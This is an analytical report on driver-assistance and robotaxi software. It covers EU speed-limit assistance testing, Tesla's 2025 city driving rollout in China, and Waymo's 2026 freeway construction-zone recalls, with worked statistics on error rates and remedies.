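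The second is a drive of up to 400 km on public roads, at least 15% of it in the dark. Cities, country roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route. The score is

distance with the correct limit displayed ÷ total distance,

and it must be at least 90% overall and 80% on each type of road. Stretches where a sign is missing, hidden or ambiguous don't count unless the manufacturer wants them to. Nor do those where a country has introduced a new sign, or changed the limit that an implicit sign stands for, within the past 12 months. If Belgium lowered the limit in its towns tomorrow, cars could go on displaying the old one for a year without losing a point.

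This exemption gives manufacturers time to change their software and keeps test results from depending on the month of the test. But a system is most likely to be wrong during the months the exemption covers. The rules on maps allow a similar delay. Manufacturers must offer an update at least once a year, free for the first seven years of a car's life, and keep the system reliable for 14 years. They don't have to ensure that owners install the updates, and inspectors who check cars already on the market are supposed to test them with the latest version.

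### An old map on a street with no signs

Suppose a car built to the EU rules has a map from the summer of 2023, and its owner lives on a side street in a Welsh town where the limit has since dropped from 30 mph to 20. The street used to have 30 mph repeater signs on its lampposts, which was unusual for a lit street, but the council has taken them down.

Coming home, she passes a 20 mph sign at the edge of the town. The camera reads it, and the car displays 20. She then turns into her street, where the camera finds no sign. Software often drops the last sign after a turn because the new street may have a different limit. The map lists the street as 30, so the car displays 30.

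The car probably displays the number without a question mark. The regulation requires one beside an assumed limit, but this limit comes from the map, so the software treats it as known. At 28 mph she is 40% over the 20 mph limit and gets no warning. With a correct map, the car would beep or push back on the accelerator within a few seconds.

A car with a camera and no map might do better here. If it kept the last limit it had read, it would still display 20, and the regulation requires it to retain that limit after she parks and restarts the car. It would be right partly by luck, because it would also display 20 if the street were one of the exceptions and a van hid its 30 mph sign.

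Taking down the repeaters helped only a little. While they were up, the camera read the same wrong limit that was stored in the map. Now only the map is wrong, but the camera has no sign to read that would correct it. The missing repeaters could have been a clue that the map was out of date, but the software does not treat a bare lamppost as evidence, and most lit streets never had repeaters.

### Right for most of the distance, wrong when the limit changes

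Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* describes a test by Thatcham Research, a British centre funded by insurers. Its engineers drove three cars about 4,500 miles on British roads over more than three weeks. They scored each car by distance, as the EU does, and by whether it displayed the correct limit each time the limit changed. *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* (Salisbury, 2026) covered the results in June.

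| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The two scores measure different things, and a simple example shows how far apart they can be. If the limit changes ten times in 20 km, and a car gets three of the changes wrong for 500 metres each, it is right for 92.5% of the distance and only 70% of the changes. In general,

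share of distance wrong ≈ share of changes wrong × (average length of an error ÷ average distance between changes).

The MG had the wrong limit for 8.7% of the distance and got 25.7% of the limit changes wrong, so a typical error lasted about a third as long as the average stretch between changes. For the BMW, the figure was about a sixth. Either the cars corrected themselves fairly soon or they made most of their mistakes on short stretches, such as villages. A wrong limit matters most in villages, but scoring by distance gives them little weight because they are small.

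Another weakness is that the score for changes depends on how soon after a sign the car has to be right. A display that is one second too late could count the same as one that stays wrong for a mile. Three cars also can't represent the whole market. Still, it is hard to dispute Thatcham's main complaint that a car can pass the EU's test and be wrong at one limit change in four.

The errors had more than one cause. The Tesla did worse in the countryside, where its map was poorer, and had trouble with LED signs. LEDs flicker too fast for people to see, but a camera can catch them while they are dark, which is presumably why the EU catalogue requires variable signs to refresh at least 1,000 times a second. Using both a map and a camera does not guarantee a good result. An MG ZS did worst, and Euro NCAP, the organisation that gives new cars safety ratings, describes the hybrid version of that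 model as combining the two.

The cars also displayed limits that do not exist on British public roads, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. A closed list would help in this case, because software that accepted only the limits in use in Britain could not give a limit of 100 mph to a driver or to an adaptive cruise control that follows the display.

Earlier tests had given some warning. In 2024 Euro NCAP found that the speed assistance in BYD's Atto 3 did not interpret signs correctly, as Business Motoring's *Too low a BYD in ADAS safety tests* reports. But Euro NCAP had rated the MG's system "adequate" after a test with only 60 miles of road driving, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Euro NCAP has since moved to drives of about 1,200 miles in three countries. A draft of the new rules, Euro NCAP (2024), gives points to systems that get the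 limit right for more than 80% of the distance and at more than 80% of limit changes. On Thatcham's figures, the MG would miss the target for limit changes and the Tesla would barely reach it.

Yousif Al-Ani, who leads Thatcham's work on driver assistance, says that errors like these are why people switch ISA off. The EU should be able to check this, because its regulation required manufacturers to report every six months, for two years from July 2024, how much of the time drivers had the system on.

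### Not yet required in Great Britain

Within the UK, ISA is mandatory only in Northern Ireland, which adopted the EU rules in July 2024. Manufacturers may sell cars without it in England, Scotland and Wales, although many models have it because they are also sold in the EU. Some coverage of Thatcham's test, including Autonomous Vehicle International's, describes ISA as mandatory in the UK without making this distinction.

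In July 2026, the Department for Transport's *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (2026) announced that the government would require 18 safety technologies, including ISA, in mass-produced cars. GreenFleet's *Government confirms mandatory vehicle safety technologies* notes that ISA drew less support in the consultation than most of the others. Ministers still have to write the legislation, and new models will have to comply 12 months after it takes effect, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms plan to mandate new vehicle safety technologies* (2026).

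One clause of the EU regulation would cause trouble if Britain copied it unchanged. Where the limit depends on the region, the clause lets a manufacturer use whichever limit is more common across the country. This is probably tolerable in the EU. In Britain, where most people live in England, it could allow a new car to display 30 mph on every unsigned street in Wales, even with an up-to-date map.

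## Driving software moved to another country: Tesla in China in 2025

Software that drives on city streets has to learn a new country's lane arrows, cycle lanes and bus lanes, as well as its speed limits. Tesla ran into this problem in February 2025, when it released driver assistance for city streets in China with very little Chinese training data.

### What Tesla released

On 25 February Tesla began sending software version 2024.45.32.12 and a new map package to cars in China. Gabriella reports in *Tesla China rolls out OTA update with urban Autopilot enhancement* that the update let Navigate on Autopilot work on city streets as well as controlled-access roads. The car could follow a navigation route through junctions, respond to traffic lights, make turns and U-turns, and change lanes.

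Many people called the update Full Self-Driving (FSD), the name of Tesla's American system, but it could do less. CarNewsChina's *No, Tesla didn’t start FSD rollout in China* (2025) notes that it worked only in cars that had Tesla's newer computer and whose owners had bought a 64,000-yuan package (about $8,800). Tesla changed the package's Chinese name that day from "FSD" to "FSD intelligent assisted driving". A source inside Tesla China told the site that the software couldn't handle some Chinese traffic situations, such as bus lanes.

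Tesla gave a broader warning three days later. The Chinese journalist 冯 reported that a Tesla video on the social network Weibo listed risks that included failing to recognise traffic lights or road signs accurately. The system was driver assistance, so drivers were responsible for its mistakes and had to pay the fines.

### Seven fines in one night

On 26 February the car blogger Chen Zhen posted a video of a night drive in Beijing that led to seven fines. The car drove in cycle lanes, crossed solid lines and went straight on from turning lanes, according to Shine's *One night in Beijing*. Fines are firmer evidence than a blogger's impressions, but these all come from one driver on one night. None of the listed offences involved a bus lane, perhaps because many bus lanes are open to all traffic at night.

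The car-review platform Dongchedi ran a more systematic test of a Tesla and two Chinese cars, the Li Auto L7 and the Aito M9. The Tesla committed 34 traffic violations, and the other two committed 14 each. Automotive World credits this test to Shine, which only reported it. *Comparison of Tesla “FSD” in China with ADAS systems of Xpeng, Xiaomi* (Bobylev, 2025) counts how often drivers took over in bloggers' livestreams, where a Tesla and a rival drove similar routes.

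| Comparison | Takeovers, Tesla Model Y | Takeovers, rival |
|---|---|---|
| Dongchedi, with Li Auto L7 | 24 | 9 |
| Dongchedi, with Aito M9 | 24 | 12 |
| Livestream, with Xiaomi SU7 | 6 | 0 |
| Livestream, with Li Auto L9 | 16 | 10 |
| Livestream, with Smart #5 | 9 | 5 |

The Tesla did worse every time. If the cars drove for the whole of each broadcast, the Tesla's driver took over about once every 10 to 14 minutes. The difference between 34 and 14 violations is unlikely to be chance if the violations were independent, but they may not be, because a car that misreads one kind of lane arrow may misread it all along the route.

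Many of the takeovers had little to do with signs or markings. Of the six in the Xiaomi comparison, one happened because the driver decided to change the route, and two because another car blocked a lane change to the left. Only one, when the Tesla tried to enter a cycle lane, clearly involved a lane's permitted use.

Blocked lane changes could also explain some of the fines. A car that recognises a left-turn arrow but can't leave the lane in time must either turn left and reroute or break the rule by going straight. Chen's video shows the violation but not whether the software misread the arrow or changed lanes too late.

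There is less evidence about traffic lights. The Standard's *Tesla working with Baidu to improve assisted driving system in China* reports that a source told Reuters cars would change into the wrong lane or drive through red lights if the driver failed to respond. In South China Morning Post's *Sci-fi to reality* (2025), a Shanghai resident who tried a Model 3 said it failed several times to read lane markings and lights. These accounts are consistent with Tesla's own warning, but they do not show how often the failures happened.

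### Good at avoiding obstacles, worse at local rules

Five months later, Tesla did very well in two larger Chinese tests. TechNode (2025) reports that a Model 3 was much better than the other 35 systems at detecting a construction barrier and getting around broken-down vehicles on highways. Dongchedi then tested 26 cars in nine urban situations on closed public roads. A Tesla Model X came first, avoiding a collision in eight of them, according to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*.

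The July tests mostly measured whether cars hit things, whereas the February test also counted broken traffic rules. Software trained in one country can often avoid a barrier across the road in another, because a barrier means much the same in Shanghai as in Texas, but the permitted use of a lane depends on local law. In July a Tesla Model 3 avoided one collision by driving into the cycle lane, which would count as a success in a test that measured only crashes.

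That probably explains much of the contrast, but perhaps not all of it. Tesla may have improved its software between February and July. A single run can also be misleading. The Model 3, for example, failed three situations that the Model X passed. Dongchedi had no American results for comparison, so its February test cannot show how much worse the software performed in China than in the United States.

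### Training without the Chinese fleet

Tesla had about 2 million cars in China but could not use their recordings to train its driving software. Chinese law requires the company to store the data in the country and to get approval before sending them abroad. Fortune (2024) reports that Tesla had kept its Chinese fleet data in Shanghai since 2021. The US government did not allow Tesla to train the software in China.

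Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called this "a bit of a quandary" in a January 2025 call with investors, transcribed in Steiner (2025), *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*. Tesla responded by training on publicly available internet videos of Chinese streets and reproducing difficult features, especially bus lanes, in a simulator. After the July highway test, Musk promoted a social-media post that said Tesla had "no local training data", although by his earlier account it had some that didn't come from its fleet.

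Software can learn from public videos what Chinese signs look like and how traffic moves around them, but the videos do not show where Tesla's own software goes wrong. Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla executive, said on the same call that the company adds difficult cases and driver interventions from its fleet to the training data. When a Chinese owner grabbed the wheel to avoid a cycle lane, Tesla could not readily add the recording to that data.

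A simulator can simulate the same bus lane at every minute of the day, but driving software can learn from it only the rules and sign designs that its programmers included. If they left out a regional version of a sign, the software won't learn that version through more simulated driving.

More Chinese recordings might not have solved the problem either. The two Chinese cars in Dongchedi's February test still committed 14 violations each, and in July Dongchedi found that the systems routinely broke basic traffic laws. Lu Guang Quan of the Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics told Dongchedi that a system trained on examples of driving can copy drivers' bad habits. If the recorded drivers often ignore the right of way at roundabouts, the software learns to do the same. Developers therefore have to select lawful examples or program the rule separately.

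Maps can replace some of the missing training. Sources told Reuters that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had sent engineers to Tesla's Beijing office to help the software use Baidu's map data on lane markings and traffic signals. Tesla denied working with Baidu on FSD and said the partnership covered only map navigation, according to Yicai's *Tesla Reportedly Says Baidu Tie-Up Is on China Map Navigation, Not FSD*. Reuters also reported that FSD in the United States could work without accurate or current navigation maps because Tesla had trained it on roads there.

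### A bus lane that closes at five

Musk named bus lanes as one of the biggest challenges in China. Many are open to cars only at certain hours, and a driver who enters at the wrong time gets an automatic ticket. He said the car has to know the time and read the sign.

Suppose a sign reserves the right-hand traffic lane for buses from 7:00 to 9:00 and from 17:00 to 19:00, Monday to Friday. At 16:58 on a Tuesday, a car passes the sign in that lane at 36 km/h, or 10 metres a second. The bus lane continues for another 2 km. (The sign, speed and distances are invented.)

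1. **Read the sign.** The label "bus lane" is not enough, because the software also needs the days and hours. If it reads 17:00 as 18:00, the car could drive illegally for an hour of the evening rush.
2. **Check the time.** The lane is open now but will close in 120 seconds. By then the car will have travelled 1,200 metres and will still have 800 metres of bus lane ahead. Checking the clock only on entering the lane would miss this.
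3. **Find the right lane.** The sign applies to the right-hand traffic lane, but there may be a cycle lane beyond it. Software that counts the cycle lane as the right-hand lane will apply the rule one lane too far to the right, and leave the car in the bus lane after 17:00.
4. **Remember the rule.** The sign soon disappears behind the car. The software must keep the hours in memory until the lane ends or another sign replaces them.
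5. **Leave in time.** If finding a gap takes 20 seconds, the car must start looking within the next 1,000 metres. In heavy traffic it should start much sooner, since the livestreams showed Teslas failing to change lanes when another car was in the way.

Small error rates add up over these steps. If the software completes each one correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). A commuter who passes four such lanes a day would then see a mistake about every two and a half days. Some mistakes would only keep the car out of an open lane, which would delay the driver but not lead to a fine.

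Elluswamy said on the January call that the driving software's memory was limited and that Tesla planned to extend it to minutes. A system that keeps only the last few seconds of data could read the sign correctly but no longer have the posted hours when the lane closes.

Bus lane hours also make the training examples confusing. A video filmed at 16:55 may show cars driving lawfully in the bus lane, while one filmed at 17:05 may show only buses there. Without a clock as an input, software has to infer the difference from the traffic or the daylight. Germany's yellow lines pose a similar problem, but there the missing information is the country rather than the hour. Internet videos add to the confusion if nobody recorded when they were filmed.

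A developer could avoid most of the difficulty by keeping the car out of bus lanes at all hours. The car would lose time in busier lanes, and it would still need a rule for crossing a bus lane to turn right. The car wouldn't need to read the sign if its map stored each bus lane's hours and somebody updated the map whenever the city changed them.

Ordinary test driving rarely includes the hardest moments. This lane opens or closes four times on a weekday, so only 16 minutes of the day, or 1.1%, fall within two minutes of a change. A test team that passes the sign 100 times at random times of day would expect to arrive during those minutes about once. On a closed course, testers can set the car's clock to 16:58 and repeat the situation as often as they like.

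### From a halted trial to December 2026

In late February 2025, China's industry ministry began requiring approval for software updates to automated driving functions. The rule came within days of Tesla's release, so Chen's fines are unlikely to have prompted it. Tesla had planned a free trial from 17 March to 16 April, but social-media users reported that the trial had stopped. On 24 March, Tesla promised to release the feature once it had approval, according to Reuters' *Tesla says will release FSD feature in China after software approval* (2025).

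Tesla also dropped the name FSD in China and now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving. *Tesla espera aprobar su conducción semiautónoma en China en 2026* (Roig Valor, 2025) attributes the change to rules that require manufacturers to describe their systems accurately. According to Segye Ilbo's *중국도 FSD 풀렸다… 한국은 언제?*, regulators restricted the term "autonomous driving" across the industry after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi SU7 in March 2025.

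Musk said in November 2025 that Tesla had partial approval in China and hoped for full approval by February or March 2026. In May 2026 Tesla listed China among ten countries where supervised FSD was available, and Engadget's *Tesla brings Full Self-Driving to China* (2026) reported that it had arrived. That seems to have been premature, since Reuters wrote in December that the Chinese system had until then been limited to highway driving and could not navigate cities.

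The Standard's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* reports that the city features began to reach owners again on 4 December 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it’s still hands-on* (2026) describes the approval as partial, with full approval still pending. According to IT之家's *6.4 万元特斯拉 TAD 辅助驾驶面向中国大陆车主分批推送*, the software corresponds to version 14 of FSD, and older cars can't run it even if their owners paid for FSD.

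Drivers must keep both hands on the wheel and take over at motorway toll stations. Tesla still warns that the system may not recognise traffic lights and road signs accurately, according to Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China*. It gave almost the same warning in February 2025.

The training may have improved more than the warnings suggest. Segye Ilbo reported in May that Tesla was running an AI data centre in China and had set up training for local roads, but it did not explain how this fitted with the American restriction that Musk had described. Nobody has yet had time to repeat Dongchedi's count of violations with the new version, so its performance in bus and cycle lanes is unknown.

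### How other developers enter a new country

Hürriyet Daily News' *Waymo gears up to launch robotaxis in London this year* reported in January 2026 that Waymo had started in London with dozens of cars, which collected data and mapped the streets with a safety driver on board. Waymo began its first autonomous tests there in April. The next step is to remove the safety driver and carry passengers, which requires approval under a new British law. The government says the cars must pass tests showing they are at least as safe, competent and careful as human drivers.

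In January, Waymo aimed to launch a fully driverless service by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis*. Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*, gives the target as September and says the company had no permit by the middle of that month.

Waymo's schedule in Tokyo is slower. It brought its first cars there in 2025 and hopes to launch in 2027 with the taxi app GO and the taxi company Nihon Kotsu, according to *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027* (Herger, 2026). Traffic keeps left in both Japan and Britain, so a car that learned on American roads has to reverse some of what it learned about which side slower traffic and turning lanes are on.

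This approach gives a company time to find unfamiliar signs before passengers depend on the software. London also has bus lanes with posted hours, and Waymo can record them during its mapping drives. Safety drivers can also report every mistake the software makes. In China in 2025, Tesla's customers supervised the software, and an ordinary owner may correct the car and forget about it.

Musk argues that a general system like Tesla's does not need high-precision local maps, which he considers very difficult to maintain neighbourhood by neighbourhood. Wayve, a British company that plans a London service with Uber, also trains its software to drive without detailed prior maps. If this approach works, a developer can enter many cities quickly. But software that has no stored rules for a bus lane has to read the lane's signs correctly on every trip.

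Tesla has also been removing human supervision in stages. In May 2026, its only cars on public roads without human supervision were robotaxis in three Texas cities. In Europe, it sought approval from the Dutch authorities first, and by December twelve European countries allowed the supervised system. EU countries are due to vote on wider approval on 15 December. Approval in one country is useful evidence of how the software will steer and brake in the next, but weaker evidence of how it will handle signs and lane rules that the first country doesn't have.

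Public results are too limited to show which approach works better with foreign signs. A Waymo co-founder said during the London tests that the company's driving AI was "generalizing very well", according to Semafor's *Waymo pilots autonomous cars in London*, but the article gives no figures. A useful comparison would count errors made before the safety driver intervenes, per hundred encounters with each type of sign or lane, both at home and in the new city. For bus lanes, it should count encounters during open hours, closed hours and changeovers separately.

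## Waymo's robotaxis and closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways without a driver in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo software director, said that crashes are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can differ on freeways. A year later, Waymo had taken its cars off all US freeways because of how they behaved around construction and police.

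### From Phoenix in April to a nationwide pause

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and recall the vehicles. For Waymo, a recall is mostly a software update, since the company owns the cars and installs the software itself.

Waymo describes what happened in the spring in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars. Waymo submitted the report in June and amended it on 2 July. In November it filed another report, 26E086, covering 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026) gives the November filing's count of incidents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026) quotes parts of the filing in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

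| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past a ramp-closure sign into a Phoenix work zone |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 20 April | Waymo begins a review and restricts freeway driving for a time |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed Bay Area lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts updating the software |
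| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | All driverless cars have the update |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars the driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | The order becomes public, and Waymo confirms a pause in all its markets |
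| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086 |

Waymo dates its return to freeways to 25 June, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts it in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) has it starting in Phoenix on 29 July. The June and July dates could both be right if the first trips carried no paying passengers, but Waymo does not make that distinction in the filing.

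Accounts of the three cars in November differ on the date. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. Waymo's filing describes three cars doing so on 9 November. There may have been two such groups, with the earlier one among the eight incidents already counted, or the DMV and Waymo may have dated one event differently. The date matters because Waymo's update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Waymo has the cars' records, so its date is probably more accurate, which would mean the update had failed within three days.

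The thirteen spring incidents happened on only three days. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. The seven cars in the Bay Area may all have met the same row of cones. If so, Waymo's engineers would have far fewer closures to learn from than incidents. There may also have been more incidents, because Waymo says it considered "other events" in May but doesn't describe them.

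### Missing a closure or choosing to ignore it

Waymo reports that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past" the ramp-closure signs. It is unclear from the filing whether the software detected the signs but failed to recognize them, or never detected them at all. Contractors had planned these closures in advance, so a list of them could have warned the cars even if none could read the signs.

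Waymo says the Bay Area incidents happened because its software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards too highly, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

The cars probably detected the cones, since they drove between them. The MUTCD recommends a maximum spacing between cones along a closed lane, in feet, of twice the speed limit in mph, or 130 feet on a 65 mph freeway. Software that treats each cone only as an obstacle can steer through a gap that wide without hitting a cone. To stay out of the closed lane, it has to recognise that the cones together form a boundary.

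Ranking hazards wrongly is a failure at the response step. The car may know that the lane is closed and still prefer it to a lane full of braking traffic. A simple model shows why the two causes are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose the software gives each manoeuvre a cost and chooses the lowest. Staying in a crowded lane costs 10. Moving into the empty lane costs

p × C,

where p is the probability that the software assigns to the lane being closed and C is the penalty for driving in a closed lane. (All the numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software ranks hazards.)

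| Probability of closure (p) | Penalty (C) | Cost of moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | Stay |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Move |
| 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 | Move |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | Move |

The car with p = 0.05 failed to recognise the closure, while the car with a penalty of 8 recognised it but gave it too little weight. The car in the last row had a milder form of each fault. Correcting either one would have kept it in its lane, because the expected penalty for the move would have been 18 with p at 0.9, or 40 with a penalty of 100. Waymo's "and/or" could therefore describe a single car with both faults as well as a group of cars with different faults.

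Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that lanes were merging and cars were "all over the place" when his Waymo sped up, drove through a construction zone and drew a police chase (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). His account fits either cause. The car may have sped up to get clear of the merging traffic, or it may have mistaken the closed lane for an open one and sped up because the lane was empty.

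Waymo could check its recordings to see how each car had classified the lane, but the filing does not show how many of the seven cars each cause affected. It also omits the cars' speeds, how far they drove, how close they came to workers and which hazards they were avoiding. It does not mention the prior map, which presumably still showed the lanes as open. If the software gave the map much weight, the map would have lowered p, just as three years of having priority lowered the commuter's expectation of a yield sign.

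### Who takes the cars off the freeway

Judging from its filings, Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews incidents on the road and can restrict where cars drive or order an urgent software fix. The company's Safety Board decides whether to hold a recall.

In May the committee restricted freeway driving the day after the seven incidents. It had been slower in April, when it began meeting nine days after the first car entered a work zone and one day after five more did. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the engineer Philip Koopman argues that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on 11 April and suspended the service without waiting for more incidents. He acknowledges that Waymo has not said whether it did any of this. Every car had the same software, which is a reason to halt the whole service even after one error. Waymo could also have kept its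 cars away from planned closures in Phoenix while it investigated, which would have cost it very little.

Waymo kept the April restriction until it had made what it calls operational mitigations, which improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them. The cars were back on freeways by 18 May, so the restriction lasted at most four weeks. Koopman interprets the mitigations as something like not driving in mapped construction zones. If he is right, they would have worked better for the planned closures in Phoenix than for a lane closure that was missing from the map or listed under the wrong lane.

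After the May incidents, Waymo said publicly that it had paused freeway service to improve its cars' performance in construction zones (SFist, 2026). The Safety Board met on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on the recall a week later. The cars began to return on 25 June, nine days after the update started.

Driving on the road could not have shown in nine days that the remedy worked. The spring incidents fell on 3 days out of 38. If such days came at random and the software had not improved at all, the chance of nine days without an incident would still be

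(35/38)⁹ ≈ 0.48.

It would take 37 days without an incident to bring that chance below 5%. The wait might be somewhat shorter, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the 38 days, so the risk on unrestricted days was higher. Waymo's evidence for returning in June must have come mainly from simulations, closed tracks or drives with a specialist at the wheel. The filing doesn't describe any of these tests, so outsiders can't judge how closely they resembled the closures the cars encountered in October.

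### The remedy, part by part

The first version of the filing, which NHTSA dates to 17 June, only sketched the remedy. The amended version lists its parts.

The update improved how the cars recognise freeway construction zones, which directly addresses the Phoenix failures. But work zones vary more than standard signs do. Crews use different mixtures of signs, cones, trucks and lights, and move them during the night. Software that learns from closures on three days may miss later ones, even if it recognises those it learned from perfectly.

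Waymo's cars now rank construction zones more appropriately against other hazards. In the model, this means raising the penalty C, which would keep the car with a penalty of only 8 out of the closed lane. It would not keep out the car that already had a penalty of 100 but assigned the closure a probability of only p = 0.05. Waymo also can't raise C without limit, because at C = 1,000 even a 2% chance of a closure adds an expected penalty of 20, which might keep a car out of an open lane that it needed to avoid a crash.

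A car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The lower speed makes a collision less severe and gives the car more time to stop, but it does not keep the car out of the zone.

Waymo changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and reduce the chance of entering them. This is the only part of its response that can work when the cameras fail. But it depends on the list of closures, including any work-zone data that road agencies share, and a crew may start early or close a different lane than it announced.

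Remote assistance staff can do more to help after a car has entered a construction zone than before. At 65 mph a car covers about 950 feet in ten seconds, so it may pass the workers before anyone has looked at the video. Help was also slow to come during an earlier blackout in San Francisco, when many cars needed it at once.

**Emergency vehicles.** The cars respond better to authorised emergency vehicles, but again only when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass patrol cars that were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, police weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while somebody clears the road ahead, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. According to Freedom Bunker, the officers were having debris removed, and several had to block the Waymo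 with their cruisers. There was no construction zone for the car to detect, so the improvement, as Waymo describes it, would not have applied.

Several of these safeguards depend on the car first recognising the zone, so together they are weaker than six independent safeguards would be. Suppose recognition, priorities, lower speed and the closure list each fail one time in ten. If they failed independently and any one of them could prevent harm, all four would fail together once in 10,000 closures. But if priorities and lower speed work only after the car has recognised the zone, the car is unprotected whenever recognition and the list both fail, which is once in 100 closures.

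### Why the incursions came back

In its November filing, Waymo describes the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. (Wilkins wrongly attributes these words to the California DMV.) Recognition was therefore still part of the problem five months after the update meant to improve it.

The update may still have had an effect. There were 13 incidents in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, but Waymo's operations had grown in between. The November recall covers 16% more cars than the June one. Waymo also enlarged its California service area in August, according to Engadget, and added freeways in Austin in September. If the cars passed twice as many closures in the autumn as in the spring, the rate of incursions per closure fell by more than half. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed or how many freeway miles they drove.

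Waymo's newer cars are another possible explanation. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also covers the sixth, which has different hardware. A remedy developed for one set of cameras and lidars may work less well with another. This would be easy to check if Waymo published how many of the eleven incidents involved each generation.

A later software release could also have weakened the remedy. Waymo updates its cars' software often, and a change to one part can alter how another behaves. A year earlier, such a change had caused its cars to start passing stopped school buses.

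The 6 November update seems to have had a narrower aim. Reducing "exposure" to closed lanes suggests routing cars around closures, not improving how they handle one. That can lower the number of incidents quickly, but it fails whenever a closure is missing from the data. Waymo has not explained how the three cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November.

### California's order and the November recalls

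The DMV's order of 11 November bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. It also noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May. Freedom Bunker reports that rules adopted in April allowed the DMV to restrict part of a driverless service. The department could so take the cars off freeways and leave the rest of Waymo's California service running.

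Waymo applied the freeway pause in its other markets too. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the freeway markets outside California. The pause is also the interim remedy in recall 26E086 while Waymo works on a permanent one.

Waymo filed another recall the same day, for junctions where a person directs traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. The car had evidently recognized the directions but did not keep following them once the officer was out of sight. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November. Driving software has the same difficulty with a bus lane's hours after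 the car has passed the sign.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The department has not announced how much evidence it requires. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 closures leads to an incursion, Waymo would need at least about 300 passes in a row without one. These would have to be at different closures, because 300 cars correctly passing the same row of cones provide little more evidence than one. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who could record what the software was about to do before they intervened.

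Even one incursion per 100 closures might be too many, because a fleet that passed 50 closures a night would have one every other night on average. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes, which is hard to do with test drivers. Waymo could run most of them in simulation, but then somebody would have to show that the simulated closures are as varied as real ones.

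### The school-bus fix of 2025

Waymo had been through a similar cycle with school buses the previous year. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why Waymo's cars sometimes moved off while waiting for a school bus. Waymo had designed them not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no trouble until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved to let the bus through.

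The car had recognised the bus and the rule, but a second rule overrode the first. In the Bay Area, too, the car may have put the sensible aim of avoiding other hazards ahead of a closure it had recognised. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers the May 2026 recall of cars that could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but fail to stop. Better cameras would not have prevented the school-bus or flood failures.

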